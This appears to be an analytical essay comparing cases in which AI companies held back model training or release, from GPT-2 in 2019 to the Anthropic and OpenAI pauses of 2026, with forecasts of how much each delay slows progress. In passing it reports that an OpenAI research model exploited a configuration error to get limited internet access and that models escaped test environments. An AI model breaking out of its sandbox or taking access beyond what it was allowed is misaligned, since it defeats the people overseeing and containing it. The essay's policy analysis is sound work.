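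Caution therefore remains the best explanation for restricting the model. Anthropic said in advance that it was waiting for better safeguards, and it released the public version with them in place.

### Anthropic's delays in November 2026

Amodei's November essay describes several delays, which some news reports treated as one. Anthropic put off pre-training its next model from November until at least January, mainly to secure the model's weights (the learned settings a thief would need to copy it) and to improve its alignment. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) quotes Amodei as saying the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models because its programs for detecting misuse were not yet good enough. Anthropic had separately limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it improved monitoring.

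*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, and about as long as other companies have typically needed to match the best public model since early 2025. Amodei thinks American models lead Chinese ones by at most 6 to 12 months, and six weeks is 12% to 23% of that.

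The effect on AI progress is probably much smaller. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used a forecasting model to estimate that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks that estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic is delaying one training run while its researchers continue other work and improve their methods, so a model that starts training in January should be better than one that started in November. The next product could still reach customers six weeks late.

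Moving staff may set Anthropic back more in the long run than delaying training because the moves, unlike the delay, have no planned end. Nolan reports that dozens of technical staff had already moved indefinitely to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from teams working on pre-training, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models). Anthropic was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.

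In its trial, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new model to help build the next. Amodei wants the law to require an initial wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

Lifland estimated what each wait would do if it applied throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research:

| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
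|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from very uncertain forecasts, and the estimates for the longer wait assume that it covers even small improvements to a model. They still suggest that a short wait before every new model matters more than a single six-week training delay, because the wait slows each round in which one model helps to build the next.

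Outsiders can't yet tell how much of the November delay was a real sacrifice. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pre-training and would have spent those weeks on post-training anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would be such an obvious deception that somebody inside would expose it. Johnson names METR, SecureBio and Accenture as outside evaluators working inside Anthropic. These evaluators could answer the question by finding a schedule from before the decision that gave a November start date.

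### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI had slowed its training earlier in 2026, after the cyberattacks involving Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. On August 18, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many other projects were waiting for more secure systems. Monitoring also used extra computing power, roughly 20% of what the monitored models needed to run. Forkast quotes Mia Glaese, who leads OpenAI's safety and alignment work, as saying, "We are very far from everything running back to normal."

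OpenAI nevertheless released GPT-6 Astra 16 days after that announcement. In September one of its research models exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again. Training had resumed by October 24, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

A shortage of chips for serving customers gave OpenAI another reason to welcome a slower pace. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that heavy use of Astra led the company in September to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. But OpenAI's August pause came before the Astra launch, so demand for Astra can't explain that pause.

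### Earlier holds

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text, but released only its smallest version. It feared people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and abuse. It released larger versions in stages and the full one that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two recent computer science graduates had already published their own copy, using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI kept working on larger models and announced GPT-3 in May 2020.

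Google had a capable chatbot called Meena by early 2020. According to the Wall Street Journal, executives refused to let its creators, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, release it because it didn't meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. Both left in 2021 to found the chatbot company Character.AI. Even after ChatGPT appeared, Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, told staff that the company had to be more careful than a small start-up because of the risk to its reputation. Google also had a profitable search engine that a chatbot might disrupt. It became less cautious when it declared a code red and rushed to launch Bard. In 2024 it reportedly paid $2.7 billion in a deal that brought Shazeer back.

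Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. The company said it didn't want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Holding Claude back may have delayed the chatbot race by some months, but it let OpenAI win most of the early users.

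OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it the following March, after months of testing and refinement. The restraint was only partial, since Microsoft put an early version into its Bing chatbot in February. OpenAI also asked forecasters how the launch might speed up the AI race, and it went ahead even though they predicted that waiting another six months would reduce the acceleration. Rivals needed about a year to match GPT-4, so OpenAI had one of the longest leads in the industry's recent history despite holding the model for seven months.

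### Comparing the holds

The table compares the state of each company when it held back. Some entries are judgements, especially those about leads, because companies don't publish what they have in development.

| Case | Evidence of danger | Lead | Finances | What the company delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Mostly speculative | About six months | Little revenue | Release, nine months |
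| Google's chatbots, 2020–2023 | False and offensive answers | Probably ahead at first | Very profitable | Release, about three years |
| Claude, 2022–2023 | Mostly speculative, including fear of a race | Ahead of public chatbots | $580 million newly raised, no product on sale | Release, almost a year |
| GPT-4, 2022–2023 | Harmful answers in tests | About a year after release | Microsoft's backing | Release, seven months |
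| Claude Mythos, 2026 | Working attacks on real software | Several months | Fast-growing revenue | General release, up to four months |
| OpenAI, August to October 2026 | Security incidents at the company | Close race | Very large computing commitments | Some training, for weeks at a time |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Incidents across the industry | A few months at most | $81 billion newly raised | Pre-training, at least six weeks |

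Companies held back releases over dangers that were still speculative, but they delayed training only after serious incidents. This fits the idea that a leader slows down when its beliefs about risk change. Anthropic said that no incident had prompted its November delay, but Johnson notes that models, including Anthropic's own, had escaped from test environments during the summer. OpenAI's release of Astra shows, however, that visible danger doesn't always lead to a long hold.

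Short leads didn't prevent restraint either. Anthropic put off training even though it expected rivals to be no more than a few months behind. But the four holds that began before 2023 all lasted at least seven months, and those in 2026 lasted four months or less. Leads shortened over the same period, so the pattern fits *Racing to the Precipice*, in which a leader with a smaller lead takes fewer precautions. Financial pressure would explain it equally well, because the companies had far more revenue at stake by 2026. The holds also aren't directly comparable, since six weeks without a training run could set a company back more than six weeks without a release.

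Money seems to have made restraint easier. Anthropic announced its training delay soon after its record share sale, and its shares rose that day. In 2022 it had fresh funding and no paying customers to lose. But OpenAI slowed its training despite enormous bills, so financial pressure doesn't make restraint impossible. Money alone isn't enough either, since Google stopped being cautious while it was still rich.

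Google and Anthropic both kept chatbots from the public for long periods, and both released one within four months of OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT. This is the best evidence in these cases that a rival's release can end a leader's restraint. Google probably acted because it feared losing users to ChatGPT. Anthropic may have had a different reason. It had held Claude back partly to avoid starting a race, and that concern mostly no longer applied once the race had begun.

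The decisions to hold back chatbots also complicate the theory that leaders hurry because they overestimate their rivals. Google might have released a chatbot sooner if it had known how close OpenAI was to a popular product. A leader can wait because it underestimates its rivals, and better information would then make it move faster.

By November 2026, Anthropic also had reason to think its main rival would accept some restraint. OpenAI had paused parts of its training twice, and on the day Anthropic announced its delay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared safety standards. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm is more willing to slow down if its rival will too. But OpenAI had already resumed training by then, so Anthropic was not simply matching an ongoing pause.

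Seven cases from three companies are too few to separate these influences. By 2026 the models were more dangerous, the companies were richer and the public was more worried, and any of these changes could have encouraged the training holds. The cases were also found by looking for examples of restraint, so to find the cause, researchers would need to compare them with launches in which a company had a similar lead, finances and evidence of danger but went ahead. They would also need to know about holds that companies never announced.
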